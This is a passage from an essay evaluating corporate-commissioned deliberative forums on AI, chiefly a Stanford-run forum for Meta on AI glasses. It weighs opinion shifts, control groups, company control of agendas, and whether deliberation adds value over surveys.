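Support for glasses that ask first rose by almost five points, but the split among people who had an opinion hardly changed. In that group, support was 49 percent before the forum and 48 percent after it, and opposition went from 35 to 34 percent. The people who made up their minds seem to have divided in about the same proportions as everyone else, so the rise in support doesn't mean that discussion won anyone over.

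Even excluding people with no opinion, opposition to always-on glasses rose from 63 to 76 percent. Participants also moved toward agreement that workplaces and schools should make their own rules. But over the same weekend and on the same platform, the same people became more evenly divided on government rules for public places.

The forum had a control group that answered both surveys, but the report compares it with participants only at the start, so all the changes in the table are before-and-after changes. In the 2023 forum, the American control group's rating of one proposal moved by 0.58 points without any deliberation, which gives a rough idea of how much ratings can shift on their own. The average rating for letting workplaces and schools decide rose by 1.3 points, which is probably too much to be explained by such a shift. It is less certain that the 0.65-point rise for user control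 of recording is too large to be explained this way.

It is also unclear how well informed these opinions were. After deliberating, 55 percent of participants could define an AI hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as true, up from 38 percent. But only 13 percent knew what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before. According to the report, deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily help people understand how AI works. People can decide whether strangers may film them without knowing how a model learns, but they may need that knowledge to judge whether a company can keep its promise to delete the recordings.

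According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, Americans preferred to let individuals decide how to use the glasses in public, while Indians slightly preferred to leave the decision to governments. If Meta wanted a single worldwide rule, the average of the two countries' responses would be a poor guide, just as a median of 6.5 describes neither camp on the hidden diagnosis. Meta could instead set different rules for each country, as long as it was willing to publish the two results separately, as Stanford has done.

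### Who chooses the questions?

Companies that commission a forum usually help decide what it discusses, so even a company that consults the public sincerely can leave out the questions it least wants answered. Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr examined deliberative projects by large technology companies in 2024 and criticized the control the companies keep over them.

The forums provide some support for this criticism. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. The 36 proposals in its main table concern what chatbots should do, and none covers who should make the rules or whether Meta should have to follow the participants' advice. The report on the wearables forum describes a trade-off between sharing data and "AI development leading to better products and services", which takes the benefits for granted.

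In each of ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, the share of forum participants who said AI had a positive impact on their lives also rose after deliberation, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. This result suits an AI company. If the share were as likely to fall as to rise each time, ten rises in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries.

This doesn't prove that the briefings favored AI, because people may like AI more after trying it or learning what it can do, or may feel warmly toward a company that has just asked for their opinion. The wearables report lists these changes without the control groups' answers, so we can't tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

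In the wearables forum, over 90 percent of participants thought that the discussion platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part, but a fifth agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have been right, because when the platform prompts quiet members, it can suggest the arguments that the group has discussed least, according to Gelauff and colleagues. That may well make a discussion fairer, but if a group has neglected an argument because it is weak, the suggestion gives it more attention than it deserves.

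The best evidence that the briefing was not slanted in Meta's favor comes from the answers about particular products. Meta sells AI glasses, yet over the weekend opposition to the most intrusive version rose by 18 points, and support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36 to 24 percent. Outside advisers had also checked the briefing materials, as they had for the agents forum, whose advisers included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

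The companies argue that they need to know what people expect of products that will soon act on their behalf. Meta calls public consultation an important step and hopes that the forum with other companies will be a model for further cooperation. OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal behavior for an AI that everyone uses. In most cases the alternative is that employees decide without asking anyone, and even a forum with a narrow agenda is better than that.

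The argument for deliberation in particular is weaker. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that deliberation gives decision-makers more considered feedback than a knee-jerk reaction would. This may be true of individual participants, but people's first answers on consent and user control pointed in the same direction as their last ones. For many of these questions, a company could have learned what it needed from a survey and spent the money on asking more people.

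Companies also decide what to do with the answers. Cohere's chief AI officer said the participants' views underscored the importance of what the company was already focusing on. OpenAI is more open about when it did not follow the public. It explains that its reviewers considered risks participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation, and admits that a largely automated process may not have enough legitimacy. Those are good reasons to treat a survey as advice, but they would be more convincing if the company had said in advance which results would change its mind.

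A convener who runs the hidden diagnosis case for an AI company would face the same difficulty. If the company asks how the assistant should answer the daughter, twelve panelists could spend a weekend on that without anyone asking whether an assistant that handles a sick man's messages should be answering his family at all. The Irish assembly's members had a say in the wording of their ballot. A company could give its participants a similar right, such as by letting each group add one proposal and having everyone rate these privately at the end.
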